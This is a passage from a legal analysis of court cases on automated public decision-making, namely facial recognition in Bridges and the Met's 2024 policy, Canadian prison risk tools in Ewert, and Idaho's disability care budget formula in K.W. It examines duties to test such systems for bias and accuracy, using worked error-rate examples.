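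If reviewers introduce more errors than they correct, providing human review for the sake of dignity also makes decisions less accurate overall. In the example above, it adds 40 wrong decisions in every 10,000, and a court or minister who thinks that acceptable should say so openly. Often there is a way to protect dignity with fewer errors. Suppose reviewers look only at the 1,000 decisions that people contest, and 250 of these are wrong. At the same rates, they correct 75 wrong decisions and wrongly change 15 correct ones. This leaves 440 wrong decisions overall instead of 540, and everyone who asks for human review gets it. However, people who are wrongly refused often do not ask.

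## A duty to find out whether the system is biased or accurate: Bridges, Ewert and K.W.

Judges in England, Canada and Idaho ruled against public bodies for failing to investigate their own systems. In *Bridges*, a Welsh police force was using facial recognition; in *Ewert*, the Canadian prison service was using risk scores; and in *K.W.*, Idaho was using a formula to set disabled people's care budgets. By contrast, Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges keep using COMPAS without a local validation study, and India's Supreme Court did not require the government to count the people who were denied rations because of Aadhaar.

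### Live facial recognition in Cardiff

South Wales Police led Britain's trials of live facial recognition, with software called NeoFace Watch from the technology company NEC. According to the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), a deployment worked as follows:

1. Officers drew up a watchlist for the occasion, usually of 400 to 800 people and mostly from custody photographs. It could include suspects, people wanted on warrants, missing or vulnerable people, and others of interest for intelligence.
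2. Cameras on police vehicles or posts filmed everybody who came within range. The software picked out each face and turned its features into numbers.
3. It compared those numbers with the ones for each face on the watchlist and gave each pair a similarity score.
4. When a score passed a set threshold, the system alerted an officer, who compared the two pictures.
5. If the officer thought they showed the same person, colleagues nearby could go and speak to that person, and search or arrest them if they had grounds.

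A low threshold flags more innocent people, and a high one misses more of the people on the watchlist.

The force used the system about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019 and may have scanned around 500,000 faces. Hardly any of them belonged to people of interest to the police. When a face matched nobody on the watchlist, the system deleted the facial data at once, before any officer could see it.

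Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who lives in Cardiff, believed that the cameras had scanned him twice, in a shopping street in December 2017 and outside a defence exhibition in March 2018. The first deployment produced ten alerts, two of them wrong, and two arrests. The second produced one alert, which correctly identified a person who had made a bomb threat at the same event a year earlier. Bridges could not prove that the system had scanned him, but the police conceded that it had. With support from the campaign group Liberty, he sought judicial review on grounds of privacy, data protection and equality.

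### The equality duty in two courts

The public sector equality duty, in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, requires public authorities to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between groups. It grew out of the Stephen Lawrence Inquiry, which examined the murder of a black teenager and in 1999 found institutional racism in the police. Parliament wanted authorities to look for discrimination before a victim had to prove it.

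Bridges argued that facial recognition software can produce more false matches for women and people from ethnic minorities, and that the police had never properly considered this risk. He did not allege that the software they used, NeoFace Watch, was biased.

In *R (Bridges) v CCSWP and SSHD* (2019), two High Court judges dismissed Bridges's whole claim. They saw "an air of unreality" about his equality argument. When the police wrote an equality impact assessment in April 2017, they had no specific reason to think the software worked less well on some faces. Even by the hearing, there was no firm evidence that it did. Bridges's expert, the computer scientist Anil Jain, had said the police would struggle to confirm whether the software was biased without knowing what faces NEC had trained it on. "The opposite is, of course, also true," the judges replied. They also relied on the "human failsafe",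 the officer who checked each match, and said the police might now wish to consider whether to investigate further.

The High Court treated the lack of evidence about this particular product as neutral, which helped the police, who could have commissioned a test when Bridges could not. The court was right that a police force cannot investigate every fault a claimant can imagine, but Jain was describing a fault that people had already found in common facial recognition systems.

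In 2020 the Court of Appeal allowed Bridges's appeal on this point on the same record. It accepted that nobody had shown the software to be biased, but considered that relying on this was to "put the cart before the horse", because the duty exists to stop an authority from inadvertently overlooking information it ought to have. An authority must fulfil the duty before and while it adopts a policy, "in substance, with rigour, and with an open mind". It cannot delegate the duty, and it must obtain relevant material that it lacks. The duty is to take reasonable steps and "does not require the impossible".

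The judges gave several reasons why the human failsafe did not satisfy the duty. The duty concerns how an authority reaches its decision, so a check on the results is irrelevant. People also make mistakes, particularly in identifying strangers, which is why judges in criminal trials warn juries about this risk. And the officer's check did not help the force find out whether its software was biased. Experiments on human review support the judges' doubts. In one, professionals followed discriminatory advice as readily as fair advice.

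The Court of Appeal in Bridges also rejected the High Court's suggestion that the police needed to do less during a trial of facial recognition. If anything, the court thought, an authority most needs to collect information about bias during a trial. A new system has no operating record, and a trial lets the authority create one.

### What 290 alerts could show

The police did have some figures. PC Dominic Edgell had reviewed deployments from mid-2017 to June 2018 and found 290 alerts, of which 208 were false.

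| | Alerts | True | False | Share of alerts that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 188 | 64 | 124 | 66% |
| Women | 102 | 18 | 84 | 82% |
| All | 290 | 82 | 208 | 72% |

White north Europeans made up 98% of the true alerts and 98.5% of the false ones. Edgell concluded that he had seen no bias. He attributed the higher share of false alerts among women to two women on the watchlists whose faces had such generic features that many other people matched them.

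The appeal judges pointed out that he didn't know how many people of each sex and ethnicity had walked past the cameras. To detect the bias Bridges was worried about, the force needed to know, for each group,

false alert rate = false alerts ÷ people scanned who were not on the watchlist.

Edgell had the top of this fraction without the bottom. Suppose the cameras scanned 100,000 people. His figures would then give very different answers for different crowds:

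| Invented crowd | False alert rates |
|---|---|
| 50,000 men and 50,000 women | Men 0.25%, women 0.17% |
| 80,000 men and 20,000 women | Men 0.16%, women 0.42% |
| 95,000 white north Europeans and 5,000 others | White 0.22%, others 0.06% |
| 99,000 white north Europeans and 1,000 others | White 0.21%, others 0.30% |

With the first crowd, the software wrongly flags men more often, even though a larger share of the women's alerts are false. The share of alerts that are false also depends on how many people on the watchlist walk past, and far fewer of the true alerts were for women. The ethnic comparison is even weaker, because only about three of the 208 false alerts were for people who were not white north Europeans, and one or two more or fewer would change the result. The figures also could not be used to work out how often the system failed to recognise people on the watchlist, since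 the people it missed generated no alert.

The force couldn't supply the missing numbers because the system had deleted the data on everyone who didn't match. The appeal judges considered this deletion crucial to privacy and wanted the rules to require it. They accepted that it made the numbers impossible to obtain, but said the software might still have an inbuilt bias that someone needed to test for.

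The force could have checked the software for bias without keeping strangers' faces. It could have run the software on people whose sex and ethnicity it already knew, such as volunteers, as the National Physical Laboratory later did, or posted someone beside the cameras to count the crowd. It also kept ordinary CCTV footage for 31 days, so staff could have estimated the make-up of the crowd from a sample, although that would have meant looking at people the system was designed to ignore.

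### NEC's training data

NEC could have helped, but it would not disclose the make-up, scale or sources of the training data. Paul Roberts, who worked for its British subsidiary, stated that these details were commercially sensitive. He also said that the data contained roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide spectrum of ethnicities, and that NEC had taken great care over it. Jain replied that this was not enough to rule out bias. A balanced training set makes equal accuracy across groups more likely but does not show that accuracy is equal, and Roberts gave no error rates for any group.

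The Court of Appeal declined to decide between the two experts, which it thought inappropriate in judicial review. It did not need to, because the question was whether the police had satisfied themselves, directly or through independent verification, that the software had no unacceptable bias. The police had never done so, and they had obtained Roberts's statement to answer the lawsuit, more than a year after they began using the system. The judges said NEC's secrecy might be understandable but did not enable the police to discharge their own duty.

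In *Loomis*, judges could still use the score as long as a written warning mentioned, among other cautions, that the maker kept its method a trade secret. In *Bridges*, the maker's secrecy did not excuse the police force that had chosen the product from its duty to check for bias. A police force can ask for test results before it signs a contract, which a defendant or a passer-by can't do.

### The other grounds in Bridges

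Bridges also won on Article 8. The court held that the rules left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. One of the force's documents allowed watchlists to include "other persons where intelligence is required", which could cover anyone who interested the police. On location, the force had written only that it had used the system at all types of event. The interference with privacy was therefore not "in accordance with the law".

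Because of this finding, the force's data protection impact assessment also failed. The High Court had approved it and warned that a court would "overstep the mark" if it second-guessed a conscientious assessment. The appeal judges rejected some of Bridges's criticisms of the assessment, but found that because it wrongly assumed the system complied with Article 8, it had not properly assessed the risks or the measures to deal with them. That reason is narrow, and would not apply to an assessment that gets the law right but the facts wrong.

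Bridges lost on proportionality. The High Court had found that each deployment was brief, public and aimed at particular people, and that the trials had led to arrests or other disposals in 37 cases where existing methods had not located the person. On appeal, Bridges argued that the judges should weigh the effect on everyone scanned as well as on him. The Court of Appeal said that the effect on each person was negligible and that weighing the combined effect was "not a question of simple multiplication". It noted that he had complained about only two deployments, and accepted that the effect on everyone may count in a challenge to a general policy. The reasoning is still lopsided, because the court weighed the effect on one person against benefits to the whole community. It would also miss unequal error rates, which can be detected only by looking at results for many people.

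The court granted a declaration that the police had acted unlawfully. The parties agreed that no other remedy was necessary, so the court did not order the police to stop using the software or set a deadline for testing it. The court found that the police had not done all they reasonably could to find out whether the software was biased, but it did not find that the software was biased.

### Ewert and the prison risk tools

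Jeffrey Ewert is Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, and is serving two life sentences for murder and attempted murder. Canada's prison service assessed him with tools that estimate psychopathy or the risk of reoffending. Some of them depend on a clinician's ratings, and none needs sophisticated software, but they raise the same problem as COMPAS because researchers had developed and tested them mostly on non-Indigenous people. The service took the scores into account when it set his security level, refused him escorted absences and considered whether to recommend parole.

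In the Supreme Court of Canada's *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the duty came from section 24(1) of the Corrections and Conditional Release Act, which requires the Correctional Service of Canada to "take all reasonable steps" to ensure that "any information" it uses about an offender is as accurate as possible. The government argued that this covered only record-keeping, such as recording a test score correctly, and two of the nine judges agreed. The majority read "any information" to include the scores themselves. The government had defended the tools as objective and scientifically testable, which Justice Wagner considered all the more reason for the service to make sure they were accurate.

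The trial evidence mostly showed how little was known about the tools. Stephen Hart, a psychologist testifying for Ewert, thought it more likely than not that they worked differently to some degree for Indigenous people, but he could not say whether the effect was tolerably small or far too large. The government's expert said the tools were valid for everyone, but the trial judge gave her evidence little weight. A 2013 study suggested that one tool did predict reoffending among Indigenous prisoners, but Hart discounted it, partly because the sample was small. The most damaging evidence came from a former head of research at the service, who testified that it had known of the concerns since 2000 and had done no research on these tools, although it had studied others and stopped using them on Indigenous prisoners.

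The Federal Court of Appeal had ruled against Ewert because he had not shown that the tools were likely to produce false results. The Supreme Court of Canada held that he instead had to show that the service had failed to take all reasonable steps, which might in practice require him to give some reason to doubt the tools. Like the High Court in *Bridges*, the lower court had required evidence of a fault before enforcing a duty to look for one.

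According to the Yellowhead Institute, the service told Ewert in 2005 that it would review its assessment tools, and two courts relied on the promised review to dismiss his earlier case. The service never completed the research, and the Canadian judges could see this when they ruled in 2018. India's Supreme Court later accepted a similar assurance, that officials would fix Aadhaar's faults, before it could know whether they would.

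The trial judge had intended to bar the service from using the tools on Indigenous prisoners until a study confirmed that they were reliable. The Supreme Court instead declared that the service had breached its duty. *Prison psychological tests must be fair to Indigenous inmates* (2018), from the news site meadowlakeNOW, reported that the service would effectively have to review the tools or stop using them, but a declaration sets no deadline for either.

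### K.W. and the Idaho care budgets

The Idaho case differs because the judge found the tool itself unacceptable. About 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities received Medicaid money for care at home or in the community instead of in an institution. Each year an assessor visited, filled in a form and entered the answers into the state's software, which began with a fixed sum and adjusted it for each answer. For one woman, it started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, before making further adjustments.

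When the state cut many people's budgets in 2011, it refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret, according to the ACLU of Idaho, which represented the claimants. A federal court blocked the cuts and ordered disclosure. The state appealed, arguing that calculating a lower budget did not deprive anyone of property (summarized in Willamette Law Online, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, 2015). The appeal court disagreed and left the injunction in force.

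In the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), Judge Winmill could examine how the state had built the formula:

- It began with 3,512 people's records from 2009 and 2010 and threw out about 1,300 as plainly wrong.
- Of the rest, 643 had identity numbers that matched nothing in the state's systems. Others were incomplete or unbelievable, including one with a budget of $24 million.
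- The statistical software could use 733 records, about a fifth of the original number.
- One region was substantially underrepresented in the data.

The state replied that 733 records were still enough to be statistically significant. That argument would be stronger if the records had gone missing at random, but the errors clustered in places such as the underrepresented region. Winmill also thought that so many known errors suggested there were others that nobody had found.

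State officials themselves estimated that the formula gave 10% to 15% of participants too little, but they answered that the average person spent less than the budget allowed. "Averages do not negate specifics," Winmill wrote. Hundreds of people could go without care they needed even if the average budget was sufficient. The majority of India's Supreme Court relied on an average in the same way in the Aadhaar case.

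He also noted that, before the state abolished a stage of human review, reviewers had raised 62% of the budgets they reconsidered. This is weaker evidence than it looks, since people whose budgets were obviously too low were probably more likely to ask for review. It matters more that the state had never counted how many participants got too little. It knew that it should recalculate the formula every year but had not. A programme manager testified that the state had intended to test the formula regularly but had stopped on legal advice because of the lawsuit.

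Appeals mattered a great deal because the tool was so unreliable, but they were also inadequate. Officials could raise a budget only for "health and safety", which no rule defined, and they gave no reasons for refusing. The state also kept the assessor's scoring booklet out of hearings because a publisher held the copyright. Nearly 39% of participants had no legal guardian. When asked how the state made sure that a person with nobody to help could appeal, the manager said, "I'm not aware that we do anything."

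Winmill based his ruling on due process and applied the *Mathews* test. He found a high risk of wrongful cuts and thought clearer standards might save money. He held that the appeal process was inadequate and that the formula's unreliability made the cuts arbitrary. He gave the state 90 days to file plans to improve the formula and test it regularly, define "health and safety", make the scoring booklet available and find every participant a competent helper. The parties' experts disagreed about how to repair the formula, so he told the parties to work out a solution together and said he would impose a remedy if they failed.

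A 2016 settlement required a new system. The ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* states that Idaho had yet to introduce a fair one, and that in 2024 the court appointed a special master, an outside expert who reports to the judge, to speed up the process. The ACLU represents the claimants, but the appointment supports its account, since courts rarely appoint a special master when a settlement is going well.

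### What each claimant had to prove

A court can rule against an authority for not knowing whether its system is biased or accurate only if the law makes that ignorance itself a breach. *Ewert* includes both claims where the law does this and claims where it does not, argued on the same evidence.

| Claim | What the claimant had to show | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bridges, equality duty | The police had not taken reasonable steps to find out about bias | Won |
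| Ewert, accuracy duty in the prison statute | The service had not taken all reasonable steps | Won |
| Ewert, constitutional right to liberty and security | Using the tools on Indigenous prisoners had no rational connection to the service's aim | Lost |
| Ewert, constitutional right to equality | The tools overestimated Indigenous prisoners' risk | Lost |
| K.W., due process | The formula and the appeals left too high a risk of wrongful cuts | Won |

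Ewert won his statutory claim because the service had never researched how its tools performed on Indigenous prisoners. Without that research, he could not prove either of his constitutional claims. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Case in Brief* (2018), a summary for the public, says authorities "must show" that the tools are effective for Indigenous inmates, but under the judgment Ewert had to prove a breach. Hill and Wolfe, who represented Aboriginal Legal Services in the case, argue that because the obligations come from the prison statute, they apply to the service's other activities as well as risk assessment. Parliament could also narrow the obligations by amending the statute, which would be easier than narrowing a constitutional right.

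K.W. won a constitutional claim without any statute on accuracy because the lawyers had the state's figures. The claimants' lawyer, Eppink, told the ACLU that they had built the case through disclosure and work with experts. Winmill awarded the claimants $400,234 in fees for work that included investigating the formula. Bridges brought a judicial review, in which a claimant seldom gets that kind of access, so a duty requiring the police to investigate helped him much more.

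### When an authority finds bias and carries on

Suppose a police force tests its software, as the Court of Appeal wanted, and finds that it wrongly flags 0.2% of white passers-by and 0.6% of black passers-by. The equality duty doesn't oblige the force to stop, because an authority that has rigorously considered the effect on equality decides for itself how much weight to give it. The force could record the finding, weigh it against the suspects it expects to catch, and keep using the software.

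Leaving that choice to the force is defensible up to a point. The equality duty requires the force to find out the false alert rate, which is a fact, but lets it decide how many innocent people an officer may stop to find one wanted person, which is largely a question of policy. The Equality Act also prohibits indirect discrimination, so a force that flagged black people three times as often would have to justify the difference. Bridges brought no such claim and had no data to support one, but a later claimant would have that data if the force had tested the system honestly.

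An authority may prefer not to know whether its system is biased or inaccurate. Idaho's lawyers advised it to stop testing while people were suing over the formula, which may have been sensible advice for the defence. Under a continuing duty to inquire, stopping is itself a breach. But if the usual remedy for that breach is a declaration, some authorities will still choose not to test.

A force could also get around the duty by running a weak test. Suppose the force in the example tries its software on 500 white and 500 black volunteers. It should expect one false alert in the first group and three in the second. There is about a 20% chance that the second group produces one or none, and the force could then report that it found no disparity. A judge who asks only whether the force made a conscientious effort, as Edgell did, might accept this.

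The Canadian statute leaves the service less room to keep using a tool after learning of problems with it, because the statute concerns accuracy as well as paying attention. Wagner wrote that the service must take steps to rely on scores that predict risk strongly rather than poorly. If research showed that a tool predicted badly for Indigenous prisoners, continuing to use it would be hard to reconcile with that duty, and the service had stopped using other tools in those circumstances.

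Judges could close some of these loopholes by specifying in the order the error rate to measure, the groups to compare, a minimum sample and a date for publishing the results. Winmill set a deadline only for plans, and a plan to test a formula does not show that anyone has tested it. Judges may feel unqualified to specify a study, but they would not have to design one alone. Jain in *Bridges* and Hart in *Ewert* had already told the courts what kind of analysis was missing.

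## Written limits on discretion: Thompson and Carlo, and the Strasbourg surveillance cases

Edward Bridges won his privacy claim because South Wales Police had no clear rules on whom to put on a watchlist or where to use the cameras. The Metropolitan Police, which covers almost all of London, published such rules in September 2024. In April 2026, in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, High Court judges Holgate and Farbey (2026) upheld the rules, mainly on the basis of their text. The judges had a blank copy of the form that officers must complete before each deployment, but they mention no completed one.

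### How a court reviews written rules

Under the quality of law test, rules must protect people against the arbitrary use of power. When rules give officials discretion, most of the argument is about what stops them from using it arbitrarily, so the court reviews the safeguards.

Two British stop-and-search cases show what limits on discretion judges look for. In *Gillan v. United Kingdom* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights found that a police power to search people for items connected with terrorism, without suspecting them of anything, violated the Convention. The guidance told officers how to carry out a search but gave no criteria for choosing whom to search, so the choice could rest on a hunch. In *Roberts* (2015), the UK Supreme Court upheld a similar power to search for weapons. A senior officer needed evidence to authorise its use, the authorisation covered a defined area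 for a limited time, and officers had to explain and record each search.

The Strasbourg judges in *Gillan* also looked at how the police had used their power. The statute limited each authorisation to a set area and 28 days, but the Met had continuously renewed an authorisation for the whole of London since the power began. The judges took this as proof that the limits did not really constrain the police. They also cited the number of searches, which rose from 33,177 in 2004–05 to 117,278 in 2007–08, and an official reviewer's finding that none had ever related to a terrorism offence. Evidence of how a power is used can therefore help a court decide whether its written limits are adequate.

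### End-to-end safeguards in Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for American intelligence, revealed that the British agency GCHQ was intercepting huge volumes of internet traffic. Several organisations and journalists complained to the Strasbourg court, whose Grand Chamber of seventeen judges ruled in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. United Kingdom* in May 2021.

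The judges accepted that a state may intercept communications in bulk to protect national security. They divided the process into stages, from collecting communications, through searching them with "selectors" such as an email address, to analysts reading some of them and keeping or sharing the results. Because the intrusion grows from stage to stage, they required "end-to-end safeguards":

- At each stage, someone assesses whether the measure is necessary and proportionate.
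- A body independent of the executive authorises the operation at the outset, when officials define its object and scope.
- Someone supervises the operation, and an independent body reviews it afterwards.

Britain failed on three points. A minister approved the warrants, the warrant applications did not state the categories of selectors, and selectors linked to a particular person did not need prior internal approval. All seventeen judges found a violation of Article 8.

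They were more impressed by the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a British court that can examine secret files. In the domestic stage of this litigation, the tribunal had found that GCHQ kept one organisation's emails for longer than its own rules allowed, which no one could have discovered by reading the rules.

Some of the judges thought the test too weak. Judge Pinto de Albuquerque wanted a judge, not just any independent body, to authorise interception, and wrote that the Court had "opened the gates for an electronic 'Big Brother' in Europe". Judges Lemmens, Vehabović and Bošnjak agreed with the finding of a violation but thought the Court had missed a chance to protect privacy more firmly against mass surveillance. Their worry has some force, because a government can cure all three faults by redrafting its procedures and continue to intercept as much as before. But independent authorisation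 and review do mean that somebody with the power to refuse the operation must examine it.

The Court dealt with facial recognition in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023). Moscow police had identified a man who travelled on the underground with a cardboard figure of a jailed protester, and then apparently used live cameras to find and arrest him. The Court called for detailed rules and strong safeguards and said live facial recognition needs the highest level of justification. It found the police had not met that standard. Holgate and Farbey discuss neither this case nor *Big Brother Watch*.

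### The stop at London Bridge

On 23 February 2024 a facial recognition camera near London Bridge station wrongly matched Shaun Thompson, a Black Londoner who volunteers with a group that steers young people away from violence, to his brother, who was on the watchlist. A court had issued a warrant for the brother for breaking bail after he was accused of seriously injuring Thompson.

The officers doubted the match but questioned Thompson anyway, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. They let him go after checking the police record on his brother and seeing a passport photograph on Thompson's phone. Big Brother Watch, the campaign group that supported his claim, says the stop lasted over 20 minutes and that officers inspected him for scars and tattoos. Human review corrected the error, but only after the stop had harmed him. Brothers often look alike, so an officer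 comparing two photographs may make the same mistake as the software.

Thompson sued in May 2024 with Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, who says she avoids protests where the police use the cameras. The Met accepted that parts of its policy were not clearly expressed and asked to pause the case while it reviewed the policy. It issued a new policy that September and paid Thompson a settlement. The claimants then amended the case to challenge the new policy, although the police had stopped Thompson under the old one.

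The remaining challenge was to the policy as written, a claim that the rules themselves are unlawful however officers apply them.

### The Met's 2024 policy

The policy allows live facial recognition in three "use cases":

- Hotspots: the police may use it where crime is high or rising, or where missing people are likely to be.
- Protective security: they may use it to guard critical infrastructure, or a public event that intelligence suggests is under threat. They used it at the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2025 and at Heathrow Airport that November.
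- Specific intelligence: they may use it where they have information that a particular person on the list is likely to be.

The claimants concentrated on crime hotspots. The policy defines a hotspot as an area 300 to 500 metres across whose crime rate, or rate of increase in crime, is in the top quarter for the local command area. Lindsey Chiswick, the Met director responsible for the technology, explained that her staff find hotspots by laying a fixed grid of hexagons over London, each 400 metres from corner to corner. They score each hexagon on the number of crimes over three years, the harm those crimes did and the number of days with crime. They then adjust each score to account for neighbouring hexagons, so that it matters little which side of a boundary a crime happened on.

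The grid makes it hard for an officer to pick a street on a whim. But a hexagon that size covers about 0.1 square kilometres, so London contains roughly 15,000 of them, and nearly 4,000 fall in the top quarter. The threshold is also relative, so if crime in a borough halved, a quarter of its hexagons would still qualify.

The watchlist for a hotspot partly depends on the place. An officer must name the main types of offending there, and the police may list people they suspect of those offences. They may also list suspects in any serious crime, people wanted by the courts and certain supervised offenders. As the Met's barrister conceded, people in these last three groups need no connection with the area.

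Before a deployment, an officer applies on the form to an authorising officer, who must consider whether the deployment is likely to achieve its purpose, whether something less intrusive would do, and whether it strikes a fair balance between policing and the rights of the people affected. Under the policy, officers are to treat clinics, schools, places of worship and similar sites as sensitive, and to consider whether cameras might deter people from a protest. The authorising officer must refuse any deployment that is not proportionate. If a deployment goes ahead, commanders keep a log and can stop the operation.

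These are detailed rules, but they differ from the Grand Chamber's requirements for interception:

| Requirement for bulk interception | The Met's arrangement |
|---|---|
| Assess necessity and proportionality at each stage | An authorising officer assesses them beforehand, and commanders must keep them under review |
| Independent authorisation at the outset | An officer within the police authorises |
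| Independent review afterwards | A board within the Met oversees the technology, while outside regulators have their own general powers |

The comparison does not prove the policy unlawful. Secretly intercepting private messages is more intrusive than using a camera announced by a sign, and English courts demand less precise rules for less intrusive measures. The Met also immediately deletes the facial data of people who match nobody. Still, the Met itself controlled every safeguard that the judges relied on to prevent it from making a badly chosen deployment.

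### How much of London?

The claimants said the hotspot rule was so broad that officers could choose almost any busy place. They relied on Martin Utley, a professor of operational research who modelled how much of London the rule covered. The Met produced its own estimates.

| Estimate | Hotspots | Hotspots plus access routes | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utley's second report | 47% | 85% | All land in the Met's district |
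| Utley's third report | 52% | 62% | Roads, tracks, paths and roadsides |
| The Met, all hotspots | 25% | Not given | London's land |
| The Met, only where cameras could go | 7.6% | Not given | London's land |

The 7.6% and 62% figures conflict less than they appear to because they were calculated differently. The Met excluded private buildings and the Thames from the area where it could use cameras but included them in the total area, which makes its share small. Utley's third report counted only roads and similar spaces for both areas. Neither figure measures the share of ordinary journeys that pass through a place where the police may use the cameras, which is closer to what a Londoner would want to know.

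The policy's wording may explain part of the remaining gap. An area qualifies if it is in the top quarter *either* for crime *or* for the increase in crime. If the two were unrelated,

1 − (0.75 × 0.75) ≈ 44%

of areas would qualify, which is close to Utley's 47%. Chiswick's scoring method, as the judges quote it, ranks hexagons by the amount, harm and frequency of crime and doesn't mention its increase. The Met may therefore be applying its policy more narrowly than the policy requires. In a challenge to a policy as written, though, the larger figure is the relevant one.

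The judges refused to admit the reports because they were not "reasonably required", the English test for expert evidence. They saw no inherent link between the area a policy covers and its lawfulness. Utley had also ignored the other limits in the policy, and the claimants' lawyers had not asked him to study how busy each area was, although their argument was about crowded places. The High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) describes the reports as covering "geographical reach or effectiveness", but the judgment describes only modelling of reach.

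The judges are right on their main point, that a rule's reach doesn't determine whether it is arbitrary. A rule allowing searches at every airport gate reaches everyone who flies without being arbitrary, while a rule letting one officer search anyone on one street would be arbitrary despite its small reach. But the Supreme Court's test in *Gallagher* (2019), which the judges applied, covers discretion that is too wide "in terms or in practice". A limit that rules out hardly any places leaves officers to choose locations by some other standard. Reach can't settle whether that standard is adequate, but it is evidence of how much the other safeguards must constrain officers, and the Strasbourg judges used it that way in *Gillan*.

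### What the court meant by an effective safeguard

The claimants' barrister, Dan Squires, argued that the proportionality section merely restated the law and asked officers to follow it. Holgate and Farbey answered that it gave practical guidance with examples and a structured method, and concluded that it "acts as an effective safeguard against arbitrary outcomes". According to the High Court summary, the structured assessment, with the possibility of refusing or changing a deployment, provides a "real and effective safeguard". Police Professional's *MPS wins judicial review over use of LFR* (2026) reported that the court had recognised "clear, precise and effective safeguards".

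The judges had shown only that the safeguard was adequate, in the sense that officers who followed the guidance conscientiously would not choose locations on a whim, whereas a newspaper reader would take "effective" to mean that it works. They had no evidence of how often the assessment led anyone to refuse or change a deployment. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which intervened in the case, counted 130 deployments between September 2024 and May 2025. The completed forms would show officers' reasons, and a count of refused applications would show whether the assessment ever prevented anything. A low number of refusals would not by itself discredit the assessment, since officers may avoid hopeless applications, but a judge could check by reading a sample of the forms.

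The claimants did offer some evidence of how the policy worked in practice. A schedule of deployments showed watchlists of exactly the same size in different places, which suggested that the Met had reused a list instead of compiling one for each location. The judges agreed that this may have happened but held that, if it mattered, it concerned the application of the policy. For the same reason, they refused to admit Carlo's account of an officer who had called a covered face suspicious.

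One part of their reasoning conflicts with figures elsewhere in the judgment. They held that once a watchlist can locate some people, adding others with no link to the area causes "no more or less intrusion" on innocent passers-by. But in the laboratory test they cited, a list of 1,000 people produced one false match in 60,000, and a list of 10,000 produced one in 6,000. At those rates, 300,000 passers-by would produce 5 false matches with the shorter list and 50 with the longer one. Longer watchlists affect innocent people because each added face is another they might resemble.

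### Claims the court did not have to decide

Squires told the judges that the claimants were not arguing that the policy was disproportionate. They also did not rely on the public sector equality duty, on which Bridges had won. The judges accepted that a policy with discriminatory effects could lack the quality of law, but said that Squires had "no more than faintly asserted" this. Nobody challenged the choice of the top quarter as the threshold.

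In Inforrm's *Live facial recognition*, the Birmingham law academic William Page called the challenge surprisingly narrow and regretted the lack of a developed argument on discrimination. The narrowness explains why the judges never weighed arrests against the number of people scanned. But a wider claim might also have failed, because the Court of Appeal in *Bridges* had called the effect on each passer-by negligible and refused to multiply it by the size of the crowd. Holgate and Farbey repeated that view. Thompson suffered much more than a passing scan, but he had settled his claim over the stop.

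An equality claim would have faced a different obstacle. Unlike South Wales Police, which had never properly checked its software for bias, the Met had commissioned an independent test. A claim about locations looks more promising, because the question would have been whether the Met had properly considered which communities live in its hotspots.

The way the claimants argued the case does not fully explain why evidence of how the policy operated counted for so little. They could have cited the reused watchlists to argue, as in *Gillan*, that the written limits failed to limit anything. The judges instead firmly separated the quality of a policy from its application. This makes it very hard to challenge the text of a policy successfully once the police have written a reasonably detailed one.

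### Tests of accuracy and results on the street

The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the Met's software in 2023 on footage from real deployments. At a similarity threshold of 0.6, the setting the Met then used, it found no statistically significant difference in accuracy by sex or race. Holgate and Farbey took this finding from Chiswick's undisputed statement and did not see the report itself.

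The result counts in the Met's favour, but it depends on the threshold, because the laboratory found that black people had more false matches at lower thresholds. The laboratory's watchlists had 1,000 or 10,000 names, while the shortest list in the 130 deployments had 13,419. When false matches are rare, a test can also easily miss a real difference between groups.

False alerts on the street have fallen a long way since the early South Wales deployments, when most alerts were wrong. From January to early September 2024, the Met recorded one false alert for every 33,435 faces, and 2.1% of its alerts were false. It raised the threshold to 0.64 in July 2024. From 11 September to the end of that year, it counted no false alerts among 453, and in 2025 it counted 12 false alerts up to 10 October. Objections based on the overall number of errors are now fairly weak.

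The Met's 2025 annual report on live facial recognition recorded ten false alerts over twelve months, eight of them for black people. Whether that is a bad sign depends on how much of the crowd was black. If the software treated everyone equally and half the crowd was black, at least eight of the ten false alerts would by chance be for black people about 5% of the time. If a third of the crowd was black, this would happen about 0.3% of the time. The pattern could also arise without biased software if black people were over-represented on the watchlists, because black passers-by would then have more faces to be mistaken for.

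The laboratory's later work on another police tool gives more reason for caution. Officers use this tool to search the Police National Database for a face taken from, say, a CCTV image. In December 2025 the laboratory reported that at a low threshold the tool wrongly returned a match for 0.04% of white subjects, 4.0% of Asian subjects and 5.5% of black subjects. For black women the figure was 9.9%. The *Guardian* reported that police chiefs had raised the threshold to reduce the bias, then reversed the decision after the share of searches producing a possible match fell from 56% to 14% and forces complained of losing leads.

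This shows how much a police force can undo by changing one number, though it does not show that the Met's live cameras are biased, because the software was different and did a different job. In *Bridges*, the High Court had thought the legal framework did not need to specify the sensitivity settings.

The benefits are harder to judge. The equality commission's statistician found that 1,707,194 people had passed the cameras in the 130 deployments. The average watchlist had 15,537 names, and on average the police identified 0.06% of them, or about nine people per deployment. The rate ranged from zero to 0.16%. Nine wanted people may be a good return for a few hours' work. But more than 99.9% of the people on a typical list were somewhere else, which supports the claimants' complaint that the lists had little to do with the place. Judging whether the cameras are worth using would require comparing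 these results with what the same officers could have achieved without them.

### Two readings of the judgment

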